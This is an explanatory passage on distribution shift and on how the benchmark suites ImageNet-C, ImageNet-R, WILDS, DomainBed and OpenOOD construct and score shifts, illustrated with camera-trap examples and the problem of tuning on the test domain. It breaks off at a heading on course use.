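# Benchmark suites in the teaching of distribution shift and robustness

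## Distribution shift and the idea of a benchmark suite

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives later, in testing or in use. For example, a tumour detector trained on slides from three hospitals may lose accuracy at a fourth. Many university courses and surveys introduce the subject through benchmark suites, which are fixed collections of datasets, splits and metrics, usually with code, that researchers use to compare methods. Well-known examples include WILDS, DomainBed, OpenOOD and the corrupted and redrawn versions of the ImageNet photo collection.

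Wildlife monitoring is a convenient example of distribution shift. Ecologists set up camera traps (fixed cameras that fire when they sense heat or motion) and get more photos than they can easily sort, so they train a classifier to name the species in each one. Even if the classifier works at first, it may later have to process photos from a new site, blurred night photos, animals whose species is not among the labels, or something else that nobody anticipated.

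### Training distribution, test distribution and ERM

Let X be a photo and Y its species label. The training examples come from a distribution P_train(X, Y), which gives the probability of each combination of photo and label. Later photos and their labels come from P_test(X, Y). Distribution shift means that P_train and P_test differ.

P_test appears nowhere in ordinary training, which goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Let ℓ(f(x), y) be the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction f(x) is when the true label is y. The quantity to make small is the risk, the expected loss over the whole distribution. Nobody has the whole distribution, so ERM minimizes the average loss on the n training examples:

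(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

If those examples are independent draws from the distribution the model will face, then for any fixed f this average approaches the risk as n grows. *Lecture 16* (2022) of CS 182, a deep learning course at Berkeley, notes that almost all supervised learning rests on this assumption and cites Zoubin Ghahramani's name for it, "the big lie of machine learning".

Testing a camera-trap classifier only at the sites where it was trained can greatly understate its error elsewhere. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used photos from twenty cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on photos from ten sites, then tested it on photos from other days at those sites and from nine new sites in the same region, with the same species. Error was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each photo to the animal,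 which removes most of the background, reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. This narrowed the gap in percentage points but increased the ratio between the two errors.

Classifiers have improved much since. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.991 for its classifier on held-out crops and 0.902 on 27,678 images from outside datasets. (F1 combines the share of a species' photos that the model finds with the share of its identifications of that species that are correct. Macro F1 averages this over species, counting rare and common ones equally.) Shift doesn't account for all of the difference, since the outside test used whole images and the animal detector missed some animals. But *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) still lists new locations as a persistent difficulty.

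### Kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y), and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, defines covariate, label and concept shift in these terms. Semantic shift, in which new classes appear, comes from work on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

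| Kind | What changes | What stays | Wildlife example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | Night photos are blurred; a blurred bobcat is still a bobcat |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Foxes outnumber coyotes at the new site; each looks as it did before |
| Change in P(Y\|X), or concept shift | The relation between photo and label | Often P(X) | A new annotator follows a different labelling convention |
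| Semantic shift | The set of classes | In the pure case, the other features of the images | A species missing from the labels walks past |

The labelling example is real. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, found that some ecologists give every frame in a burst of photos the same species, including frames the animal has already left, while others label frame by frame. An identical photo of empty grass can therefore carry two different labels. (In their dataset the noise is equally present in the training and test data. It would become a shift if one convention prevailed at the old sites and the other at the new ones.)

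Real shifts rarely fit just one row of the table. A new camera site changes the background, light and camera angle, and also the mix of animals. Even a pure label shift can change P(Y|X). Suppose a dim shape at dusk fits a coyote and a grey fox equally well, and nothing else. Where coyotes are nine times as common as foxes, "coyote" is the right answer 90% of the time; where the ratio is reversed, it is right only 10% of the time. P(Y|X) has changed for that photo, even though the animals look the same and the annotators label as they did before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) also marks P(Y|X) as changing under label shift. It is therefore safer to keep "concept shift" for cases where the labelling itself changes.

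If every training photo was taken during the day, the training data do not show how night photos should be labelled, and it makes little sense to ask whether P(Y|X) "stayed the same" for them. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when test data are unlike anything in training, and proposes a replacement.

The terminology is also inconsistent. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "label shift" as another name for semantic shift, whereas the textbook uses it to mean a change in the frequencies of known classes. The difference matters in practice because the textbook's correction for label shift works only if the new data contain no unfamiliar classes. Terms such as "temporal" or "environmental" shift describe where a shift came from, which is mostly independent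 of which factor changed, as the University of Pennsylvania course notes *distribution shift* point out.

### Three tasks that look alike

A student with a folder of camera-trap photos could be working on any of three problems, which differ in which data the learner can use before testing and in what counts as a good answer.

In domain generalization, the learner gets labelled photos from several domains (a domain is data from one source, here one camera) and none from the test camera. The hope is that patterns that hold across the training cameras also hold at the new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, consider this setting the closest approximation to real prediction problems, where nobody can foresee all the discrepancies between training and test data.

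Domain adaptation also allows the use of data from the target domain, usually without labels. An ecologist, for example, may have photos from the new site that nobody has sorted yet. These photos help a lot. Under covariate shift, for instance, Dive into Deep Learning describes training a second classifier to tell old photos from new ones and using its output to estimate the ratio β(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x) for each training photo. ERM is then run again with each photo's loss multiplied by β(x), so that training photos resembling the new site count for more. The method fails if the new site yields photos that had no chance of occurring in training, because the ratio is then infinite.

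In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the learner trains on labelled photos of the known species and must flag test inputs unlike the training data so that a person can look at them. A simple baseline is to withhold the classifier's answer when its confidence, measured as the highest class probability, falls below a threshold. Some methods also train on a collection of known outliers, a technique called outlier exposure. Yang and colleagues report that this can work much better, but that the results depend heavily on how the collected outliers relate to the ones that turn up later.

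For the blurred bobcat, the correct response in domain generalization and domain adaptation is "bobcat". This is also correct in most OOD detection research, which aims to reject new classes and leave familiar ones alone. But Yang and colleagues allow for high-risk uses, such as medical imaging, in which a model should refuse any input that departs from its training conditions, and there it would be right to flag the blurred image. The missing species is a clearer case, because no label on the list is correct and only a detector can do well. Widely used wildlife classifiers have no such detector. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) includes SpeciesNet among these closed-world systems. SpeciesNet was trained to recognize about 2,000 species from more than 60 million images.

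Teaching mixes the tasks up partly because the same photos can serve all three. Most datasets in WILDS come with unlabelled data, some of it from the test domains, and a student who uses the test-domain data has moved from generalization to adaptation without changing datasets. Whether the test includes new species depends on how the organizers prepare it. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) deliberately tested on a new region with species absent from training. Koh and colleagues built on the 2020 edition of the same competition but removed any test image whose class did not occur in the training set.

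Testing for distribution shift this way requires knowing what data the model was trained on, and nobody fully knows this for models pretrained on huge collections of web images. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that such models have probably been trained on images from most existing test domains, which undercuts the assumption that the target domain is new. The definition used in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has also had to change. For CLIP, a model that matches images with text, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an OOD input as one that fits none of the class names supplied by the user. A lynx is then OOD for a user who didn't list lynxes, even if CLIP was trained on many images of them.

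### What a suite fixes, and what a leaderboard adds

A benchmark suite fixes the data, the split, the metric and the rules in advance. For example, the camera-trap dataset of Koh and colleagues contains 203,029 photos from 323 cameras, with 182 labels, one of which is "empty". The split assigns 243 cameras to training, 32 to tuning and the remaining 48 to the final test.

The choice of metric can change how severe a distribution shift appears. An ERM model's macro F1 fell 16 points, from 47.0 on new photos from the training cameras to 31.0 on photos from the test cameras, while its accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because rare species are often the ones conservationists most need to count.

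A benchmark suite also has rules on things such as outside training data and the choice of model settings. Without them, a better score might only mean that someone had trained on more photos or had tuned their model on images from the test cameras.

A leaderboard ranks submissions by their score on the fixed test set, either publicly or within a class. It shows newcomers what the best methods achieve and gives them a reason to try again. Each new attempt that uses the last test score fits the method a little more closely to the particular cameras in that test set. Koh and colleagues warn developers about this overfitting, especially on datasets with few test domains, such as their tumour dataset, which has a single test hospital.

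### Known environments and unknown ones

Call each site or set of conditions an environment e, with its own distribution P_e and its own risk R_e(f). A suite contains K test environments, and a simple score is the average risk over them:

(1/K) Σ R_e(f), for e = e₁, …, e_K

Some datasets use the worst case instead. Either way, the list of domains is finite and fixed before the test. Koh and colleagues formally define the training and test distributions as weighted mixtures of the same D domains, so a "new" camera is one that had zero weight in training.

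The ecologists care about another quantity, the expected risk over the environments their classifier will run into:

E[R_e(f)], for e drawn from Q_t

Here Q_t is the distribution of environments at time t. Nobody knows it, and new kinds of environment keep joining it.

The suite's average is a good estimate of this second quantity provided the K environments are drawn at random from a fixed Q, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call a "meta-distribution" over domains. Camera traps come fairly close to meeting this condition. Koh and colleagues divided their cameras at random, so the 48 test cameras are decent evidence about one more camera from the same collection. Precision depends largely on the number of cameras, so another thousand photos from the same 48 would add little. But drawing more cameras from today's Q gives no evidence about kinds of environment that Q does not yet contain.

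This is the difference between enumerated shift and open-ended novelty. An enumerated shift belongs to a list fixed before testing. Blur is the clearest example, since a benchmark builder can produce it on demand at any strength. The new site also counts because "new site" was on the list, even though the particular site is unfamiliar. So does the missing species, provided somebody thought to hold some species out. Making the list longer makes the test harder, but the list is still fixed in advance. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) expanded the candidate labels from the species known at each camera to all 1,096 classes in its data, and every model did worse. Lists also become outdated. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that the training data of web-scale models may already include the familiar image distortions, and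 they offer six new ones instead.

Open-ended novelty is a kind of change that nobody who built or tested the model had listed. A real wildlife example comes from Jicarón Island off Panama, where researchers had installed camera traps to document capuchin monkeys using stone tools. According to the Max Planck Society's *Capuchin monkeys caught abducting baby howlers*, the doctoral researcher Zoë Goldsborough was going through the footage in 2022 when she saw a capuchin carrying an infant howler monkey on his back. Five years of earlier data contained nothing like it. Over 15 months, five young male capuchins carried eleven howler infants.

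A species classifier might well label those photos "capuchin", and by its metric it would be right. A detector for unknown species would not flag them either, if both monkeys were on its list. The loss function has no term for what was new in the picture, and the suite has no score for the event, so the problem would not show up even as a low score.

Students who learn about distribution shift from benchmark suites practise improving performance on a known list of environments. This may give them a sound basis for reasoning about environments outside the list, or it may narrow their idea of what shift is. Teachers also have to decide whether to start with the causes of shift and the assumptions behind each method, and introduce the suites later.

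## How the main suites construct a shift and score it

A benchmark suite needs test data that differ from the training data. Designers can use code to corrupt clean photos, search for cartoons of objects that appear only in photos in the training data, sort existing records by hospital or year, or borrow a second dataset whose classes are absent from the training data. The choice matters for teaching because it largely determines what one can conclude from a score. The original papers date from 2019 to 2023 and mostly tested networks that are now old, so their results are useful mainly for seeing how each metric behaves.

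### ImageNet-C: fifteen kinds of damage

In the late 2010s, most robustness research in computer vision dealt with adversarial examples, images that an attacker alters very slightly, by calculation, to fool a particular classifier. Fog and camera shake have no such target. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C to measure how classifiers cope with ordinary damage on average. Let C be a set of corruptions, each of them a function c that turns a clean photo x into a damaged one, c(x). A classifier's corruption robustness is its expected accuracy over that set:

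E [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ], for c drawn from C

Adversarial robustness replaces this average with the worst case over all small changes to x. The two researchers also wanted a fixed public list of corruptions, so that nobody could change the test or report only the corruptions that suited their method.

The clean photos are ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which cover 1,000 classes. Code applies fifteen corruptions to each of them:

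- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes in five severities, from barely visible to devastating. That makes 75 damaged versions of every photo, or 3.75 million test images. There is some randomness within a type (every fog cloud is different), but the object and its label stay as they were. This is the great convenience of a synthetic shift. If a network recognizes a frog in the clean photo and misses it under impulse noise, the noise is to blame. (Strictly, it is the noise plus a little compression, since the benchmark stores all its images as lightly compressed JPEGs.)

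A model may train on ImageNet and any other data, including other distortions, but should not train on the fifteen corruptions. The benchmark is meant to measure robustness to corruptions the model has not been trained on, and training on these fifteen would make it look more robust than it is. For tuning, Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions, one for each group: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. But Gaussian blur looks much like defocus blur, so tuning on the four also partly prepares a model for the fifteen.

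Scoring starts from E(s,c), the model's top-1 error for corruption c at severity s, which is the share of images where its first-choice label is wrong. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the metric divides by the errors of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012. The result is the corruption error, CE:

CE(c) = Σ E(s,c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s,c), with both sums over s = 1, …, 5

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the fifteen CE values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, scored 76.7.

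A second metric, relative mCE, measures how much worse a model gets. It subtracts the clean error before dividing:

Relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σ [E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

The two metrics can rank two networks in opposite orders. On clean photos AlexNet's error was 43.5% and ResNet-50's was 23.9%. JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error to 60.7% and ResNet-50's to about 47%. ResNet-50 was still more accurate, but its error had risen by 23 points, compared with 17 for AlexNet. Its relative mCE over all fifteen corruptions was 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that newer networks did better on damaged photos mostly because they did better on photos generally.

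### A tie that depends on the average

An mCE can also hide which corruptions a model handles poorly. Two invented models, A and B, both have a clean error of 20% and a CE of 60 on thirteen of the corruptions. They differ only on impulse noise, which bit errors can cause, and on brightness, which varies with daylight. AlexNet's real average errors on these two are 92.3% and 56.5%.

| | Impulse noise: error (CE) | Brightness: error (CE) | mCE | Plain average error | Relative mCE |
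|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 36.9% (40) | 45.2% (80) | 60 | 46.9% | 83 |
| Model B | 73.8% (80) | 22.6% (40) | 60 | 47.8% | 77 |

Both models have an mCE of (13 × 60 + 40 + 80) / 15 = 60. But an ecologist whose cameras run from dawn to dusk would want model B, which makes half as many mistakes when the brightness changes, while someone whose images arrive over a faulty connection would want model A.

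Three reasonable ways of averaging the same error rates rank models A and B differently. Their tie in mCE depends partly on AlexNet's error rates. A 40-point difference in CE amounts to 36.9 points of actual error on impulse noise but only 22.6 points on brightness, because AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness. Model A is therefore ahead by about one point in plain average error, or some 36,000 of the 3.75 million images. Model B is ahead in relative mCE, because brightness raises AlexNet's error by only 13 points, so model A's increase of 25 points there counts as almost double.

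None of the three gives more weight to corruptions that occur more often. Hendrycks and Dietterich's general definition allows for real-world frequencies, but the mCE gives frosted glass the same weight as motion blur. A student can fix this for a particular application by reporting the fifteen values and stating the chosen weights.

### ImageNet-R and its relatives

Some researchers doubted that results on synthetic damage carry over to shifts that arise naturally. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced several test sets to examine this, and ImageNet-R is the best known. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings". ImageNet-R contains the kinds of images this excluded, with 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, sculptures, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys.

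The team searched mainly on Flickr, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid annotators then picked out the pictures that showed a lighthouse, and graduate students checked the result. Using only 200 classes made renditions easier to find, since some objects, such as strawberries, are pictured more often than others, such as radiators. It also kept the labels accurate, because with all 1,000 classes annotators would have had to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier.

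The score is top-1 error, reported beside the same model's error on ordinary ImageNet photos of the same 200 classes. ResNet-50 had an error of 63.9% on the benchmark and 7.9% on the ordinary photos, a gap of 56 points. The two sets of images share their classes but differ in most other ways. A cartoon of a lighthouse, for example, has no matching photograph. An ImageNet-C result can be traced to noise, but there is no similar way to tell how much of this gap comes from unusual textures, simplified shapes or missing backgrounds.

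Judging a model by the gap alone would also be a mistake. One network in the paper was trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. Its gap was only 43.5 points, much smaller than ResNet-50's, but it did worse than ResNet-50 on both sets, getting 25.1% of the photos and 68.6% of the renditions wrong. The gap shrank because the photo error rose more than the rendition error did.

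Hendrycks and colleagues used metadata to study shifts in how a picture is taken, changing one factor at a time. In their StreetView StoreFronts dataset, a model is trained on shopfronts photographed in North America in 2019 with a new camera system. Separate test sets change the year, the country or the camera and keep the other two fixed. This is closer to the control that ImageNet-C offers, but with real images.

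ImageNet-Sketch is one of two other ImageNet test sets that often appear beside ImageNet-R. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to test a training method that pushes networks to use overall structure instead of colour and texture. It contains more than 50,000 sketches and covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) points out that the content of ImageNet-Sketch is in effect a subset of ImageNet-R's, so good results on both are not fully independent successes.

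*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photos from 200 classes. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), its makers ran a ResNet-50 on photos that users had uploaded and tagged, then kept only those it confidently misclassified. The photos have no common cause of difficulty comparable to fog. ResNet-50 fails on them by design, but a different network might classify many of them correctly.

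### WILDS: shifts with a recorded source

Koh and colleagues considered corruptions and cartoons good for controlled experiments, but doubted that they represent the shifts that occur in real use. For WILDS, they worked with specialists in each field to adapt ten existing datasets. The domains come from recorded facts such as the hospital, the year or the author of a review. The table gives their scores for ordinary ERM training.

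| Dataset and task | Source of the shift | Score | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam: name the species | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17: find tumour tissue | Hospital | Average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1: identify a genetic treatment from cell images | Experimental batch | Average accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA: predict results of biochemical tests | Molecular structure | Average precision | 34.4 | 27.2 |
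| GlobalWheat: find heads of wheat | Country and imaging session | Average accuracy over sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments: detect toxic comments | Demographic group mentioned | Worst-group accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW: classify land use from satellite images | Year and region | Worst-region accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap: estimate wealth from satellite images | Country, urban or rural | Lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.60 | 0.45 |
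| Amazon: predict a review's star rating | Reviewer | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150: complete code | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

The first five datasets are domain generalization problems. CivilComments has subpopulation shift. Every group in its test set also occurs in training, but may be rare, and the model should do well on each group. The last four datasets combine domain generalization and subpopulation shift.

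For subpopulation shift the usual score is the worst case over domains, so the quantity to make small is

max R_d(f), over all test domains d

where R_d(f) is the model's risk on domain d. An average would let a model neglect a small group at almost no cost. On CivilComments, ERM was right about 92.2% of all comments but only 56.0% of those in its worst group. (The groups are the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities, such as Muslim or female.) The Amazon score is a milder version of the same idea. It ranks reviewers by the model's accuracy on their reviews and reports the one a tenth of the way up from the bottom.

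The satellite dataset FMoW shows why the combination matters. The model assigns each image to one of 62 categories of building or land use. Researchers train it on images from before 2013, tune it on images from 2013 to 2015, and test it on images from 2016 onwards. The score is the model's accuracy in whichever of five world regions it does worst. Africa has far fewer images than the Americas. When Koh and colleagues included some of the later images in training, worst-region accuracy was 48.6%. Under the official split, which has no later images in training, it fell to 32.3%. The differences between regions appeared only when the test images came from later years than the training images.

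### What counts as a drop

The 48.6% in that comparison took care to obtain. Subtracting a model's score on new domains from its score on fresh data from its training domains can overstate the effect of the shift, because the new domains may be harder. Wheat heads are difficult to tell apart in dense fields, so a model would do worse in a densely planted region even if it had trained there. Where the data allow, Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to put some test-domain data into training and keep the test set unchanged. Any improvement then comes from training on the test domain.

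The two methods can give considerably different results. On the cell images of RxRx1, accuracy was 35.9% on new images from the training batches and 29.9% on new batches, a drop of 6 points. When the training set included some images from the test batches, accuracy on those batches was 39.8%, so the drop measured this way is 9.9 points. The easy method is good enough for the camera traps because the cameras are split at random, so neither set should be harder than the other.

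Koh and colleagues had three criteria for including a dataset. The shift had to be realistic, and ERM had to do substantially worse under it. The dataset also had to provide "leverage", meaning enough training domains, with enough information about them, for a method to have some chance of learning to handle the shift. They required leverage because no model can be expected to generalize to an arbitrary shift.

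The second criterion limits what students can conclude from the table. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post about the suite, the team also looked at datasets from autonomous driving, policing and computational biology, but left them out because performance did not drop much or because something other than shift explained the disparities. In one of them, the task was to predict whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police was carrying a weapon. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between locations, but training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help them. The data for those groups seemed to be noisier, possibly because of biased policing. Because WILDS excluded datasets without a large drop, its ten large drops do not show that natural shifts usually do much harm.

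WILDS also comes with a Python package that downloads the data, applies the splits and computes the scores, which saves a class a lot of work. For tuning, it provides validation domains, such as the 2013–2015 satellite images, that are separate from both the training and test domains.

### DomainBed: hide one domain, train on the rest

Tuning was one of the main reasons for building DomainBed. By 2020 there were dozens of algorithms for domain generalization, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, then at Facebook AI Research, found the published results hard to compare. Papers used different datasets and networks, and some did not explain how their authors had chosen hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training itself does not adjust. DomainBed runs nine algorithms under the same conditions on seven image datasets. (Plain ERM turned out to be about as good as the specialized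 methods.)

PACS is a typical DomainBed dataset. Its four domains are photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, all with the same classes. DomainBed trains a model on three domains and tests it on the fourth, repeats this with each domain as the test domain, and averages the results. ERM scored 97.8% on photos, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons, for an average of 85.7%. The other datasets include Terra Incognita, which uses the camera-trap photos of Beery and colleagues, and two versions of the MNIST handwritten digits, one rotated and one coloured.

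The hidden domain's images and labels are on the same disk as the rest, so the domain is unseen only because researchers agree not to use it. For each algorithm and hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and trained a network with each. They then compared three rules for picking one of the 20 networks.

- **Training-domain validation.** Set aside 20% of the images in each training domain and pick the network that is most accurate on them. This assumes that the hidden domain resembles the training domains.
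- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.** Hold out each training domain in turn, train on the others and test on the one held out. Pick the settings with the best average and retrain on all the training domains. This assumes that the training domains and the hidden domain are draws from one common distribution over domains.
- **Test-domain validation, or the "oracle".** Pick the network that is most accurate on labelled images from the hidden domain.

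The oracle rule contradicts the premise that the hidden domain is unseen. An ecologist about to install a camera at a new site can't apply the rule without labelled photos from that site. If the ecologist has some, using them only to choose a learning rate would be wasteful, since the model could also train on them. Either way, an oracle score doesn't measure how well the model would have done at an unseen site.

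DomainBed keeps the images used for choosing a network separate from those used for the final score, so the oracle does not overfit to particular test images in the ordinary sense. But it still uses information about the hidden domain, and even a little can have a large effect. This is clearest in Colored MNIST, where the relation between colour and label changes from one domain to the next. A network that relies on colour can do well in training and then fail on the hidden domain. The table compares ERM with invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every domain.

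| How the network was picked | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM has no advantage over ERM on the coloured digits with training-domain validation, but it leads by almost 12 points with the oracle. Picking one network out of 20 conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information about the hidden domain, and here that was enough to raise IRM's accuracy by 18 points. The oracle also moves IRM from one point behind ERM on the seven-dataset average to slightly ahead, entirely because of Colored MNIST. ERM still leads on the other six datasets under the oracle, by about 71% to 69%.

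A student who tunes on the test domain and reports the result as domain generalization could therefore credit the algorithm with a gain that came from the labels. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle a valid way to benchmark. They report it as a rough sign of how much selection might improve, limit it to 20 looks at the test domain, and do not allow training to stop early when the score happens to be high. They recommend that a domain generalization algorithm come with its own rule for choosing hyperparameters, and they consider it incomplete without one.

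Neither of the two legitimate rules is best everywhere. In DomainBed, training-domain validation generally did better than leave-one-domain-out. On WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that validating on separate domains worked at least as well as validating on the training domains. They suggest that the number of domains may explain the difference. Results on 32 validation cameras are a reasonable guide to results on 48 others, while performance on cartoons may be a poor guide to performance on sketches.

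### OpenOOD: inputs with no right label

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a model can recognize inputs that belong to none of its labels, whereas every test input in the suites so far has a correct label. The suite was a response to unreliable comparisons between detection methods. Some papers reported only the datasets on which their method did well, and scores on some benchmarks were above 99%, which left no room for meaningful improvement. The first version put 35 methods into one codebase with nine benchmarks, four for OOD detection and five from the neighbouring fields of open-set recognition and anomaly detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) concentrated on OOD detection and extended the experiments on ImageNet.

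An OOD benchmark treats one whole dataset as normal and other datasets, with different classes, as outliers. In version 1.5 the normal data might be CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as airplane and bird. The near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show individual objects. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. The makers removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenery collection because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Otherwise, the benchmark would have penalized detectors for correctly accepting those images as normal.

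"Near" and "far" do not always mean quite the same thing. In the first version, Yang and colleagues defined near-OOD images as differing from the normal ones only in their classes, and far-OOD images as also differing obviously in style. That definition is hard to apply to ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that almost any image is close to one of them. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues instead sorted the outlier sets by how well existing detectors did on them, and called the harder sets near. Those detectors therefore do worse on the near sets by construction, and a future detector could do better on a near set than on a far one.

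A detector gives every input x a score S(x) for how unusual it seems, and it flags x if the score reaches a threshold. The main metric, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random normal input, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P( S(outlier) > S(normal) ) + ½ P( S(outlier) = S(normal) )

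Suppose four photos of known animals score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three photos of unknown animals score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The unknown animal has the higher score in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of one known and one unknown animal, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 92%. Random guessing gives 50%. On the full ImageNet benchmark, the simple baseline that uses the highest class probability had an AUROC of 76.0% on near-OOD sets and 85.2% on far-OOD sets.

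Using a detector requires choosing a threshold, and the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR@95) measures its errors at one such threshold. In version 1.5 the outliers are the positive class, so the threshold catches 95% of outliers, and FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs that the detector also flags. In the first version the normal inputs are the positive class, so the threshold lets 95% of normal inputs through, and FPR@95 is the share of outliers that also get through. Lower is better in both cases, and swapping the classes doesn't change AUROC. But the two FPR@95 figures measure different errors, so a student who copies one from each paper into the same table can't compare them directly.

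Neither metric depends on how common outliers are, but the ecologist's workload does. If 100 of 10,000 camera-trap photos show an unknown species, a detector with an FPR@95 of 40%, as version 1.5 defines it, flags 95 of those 100 and 3,960 of the 9,900 ordinary photos. The ecologist then has to check 4,055 photos, of which about one in 43 shows an unknown species. If half of all the photos showed unknown species, the detector's AUROC and FPR@95 would be the same, but about 70% of its flags would be correct.

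OpenOOD has had a version of the oracle problem. Many detectors have hyperparameters, and earlier papers often tuned them on the test outliers. For methods that use outlier exposure, the first version supplied the whole Tiny ImageNet training set as the known outliers, even though Tiny ImageNet was one of the near-OOD test sets for CIFAR. As Zhang and colleagues observe, this turned detection into supervised classification, since the model could learn the classes it was supposed to detect as unfamiliar. Version 1.5 keeps the classes of the training, validation and test outliers separate, but the validation outliers still come from some of the same image collections as the test outliers, so tuning can fit the look of a collection even when the classes are new.

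Version 1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" setting, which reuses ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. Here the normal test data include corrupted photos and renditions of known classes, which the detector should accept while still flagging new classes. A detector that reacts to anything unusual can do well in the standard setting, where most far-OOD images differ from the normal data in appearance as well as class. It does worse in the full-spectrum setting, where a blurred photo of a dog counts as normal. Zhang and colleagues found this setting a serious challenge for every current approach.

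The full-spectrum setting also shows that what counts as an outlier is partly a decision by the benchmark's makers. The version 1.5 paper formally defines a distribution as OOD, roughly, if nearly all its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. Cartoon lighthouses seem to meet this definition, because ImageNet's annotators deliberately excluded cartoons, but the full-spectrum setting treats them as normal because "lighthouse" is on the list of labels. This is sensible for a model that names objects, but high-risk uses that call for refusing any unfamiliar input would need the opposite scoring.

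### What the suites vary and what they never vary

The things a suite holds constant are easy to forget, since they cannot affect any of its scores.

| Suite | What it varies | What it never varies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | The type and severity of fifteen corruptions | The underlying photo and its class; each image gets one listed corruption, never a combination |
| ImageNet-R | The medium and style of the picture | The 200 classes, all of them familiar from training |
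| WILDS | The camera, hospital, region, year, author or other recorded source | The task and the scoring rule within each dataset; the domains, which all come from data already collected |
| DomainBed | Drawing style, rotation, colour, location or image source, and which domain is hidden | The classes, which are the same in every domain; the task, which is always image classification |
| OpenOOD | The unfamiliar classes and, in the full-spectrum setting, the corruption or style of familiar ones | The list of known classes; the rule that an image is an outlier only if its class is missing from that list |

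## How courses and surveys use the suites

Teachers can use a benchmark suite in three ways. They can show a few of its images to illustrate distribution shift, assign it as material for a student project, or organize their teaching of shift largely around its list of datasets. If suites narrow students' idea of shift, the effect should be strongest with the third use, because students then have no other overview of the subject.

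Nobody appears to have counted how many courses use the suites in each way. Web searches for the suites by name, and for recent syllabi on robustness and shift, find about a dozen courses with public pages. This sample favours courses that mention a suite, so it is more useful for describing how teachers use suites than for estimating how many do.

### Lectures, projects and readings, 2022–2024

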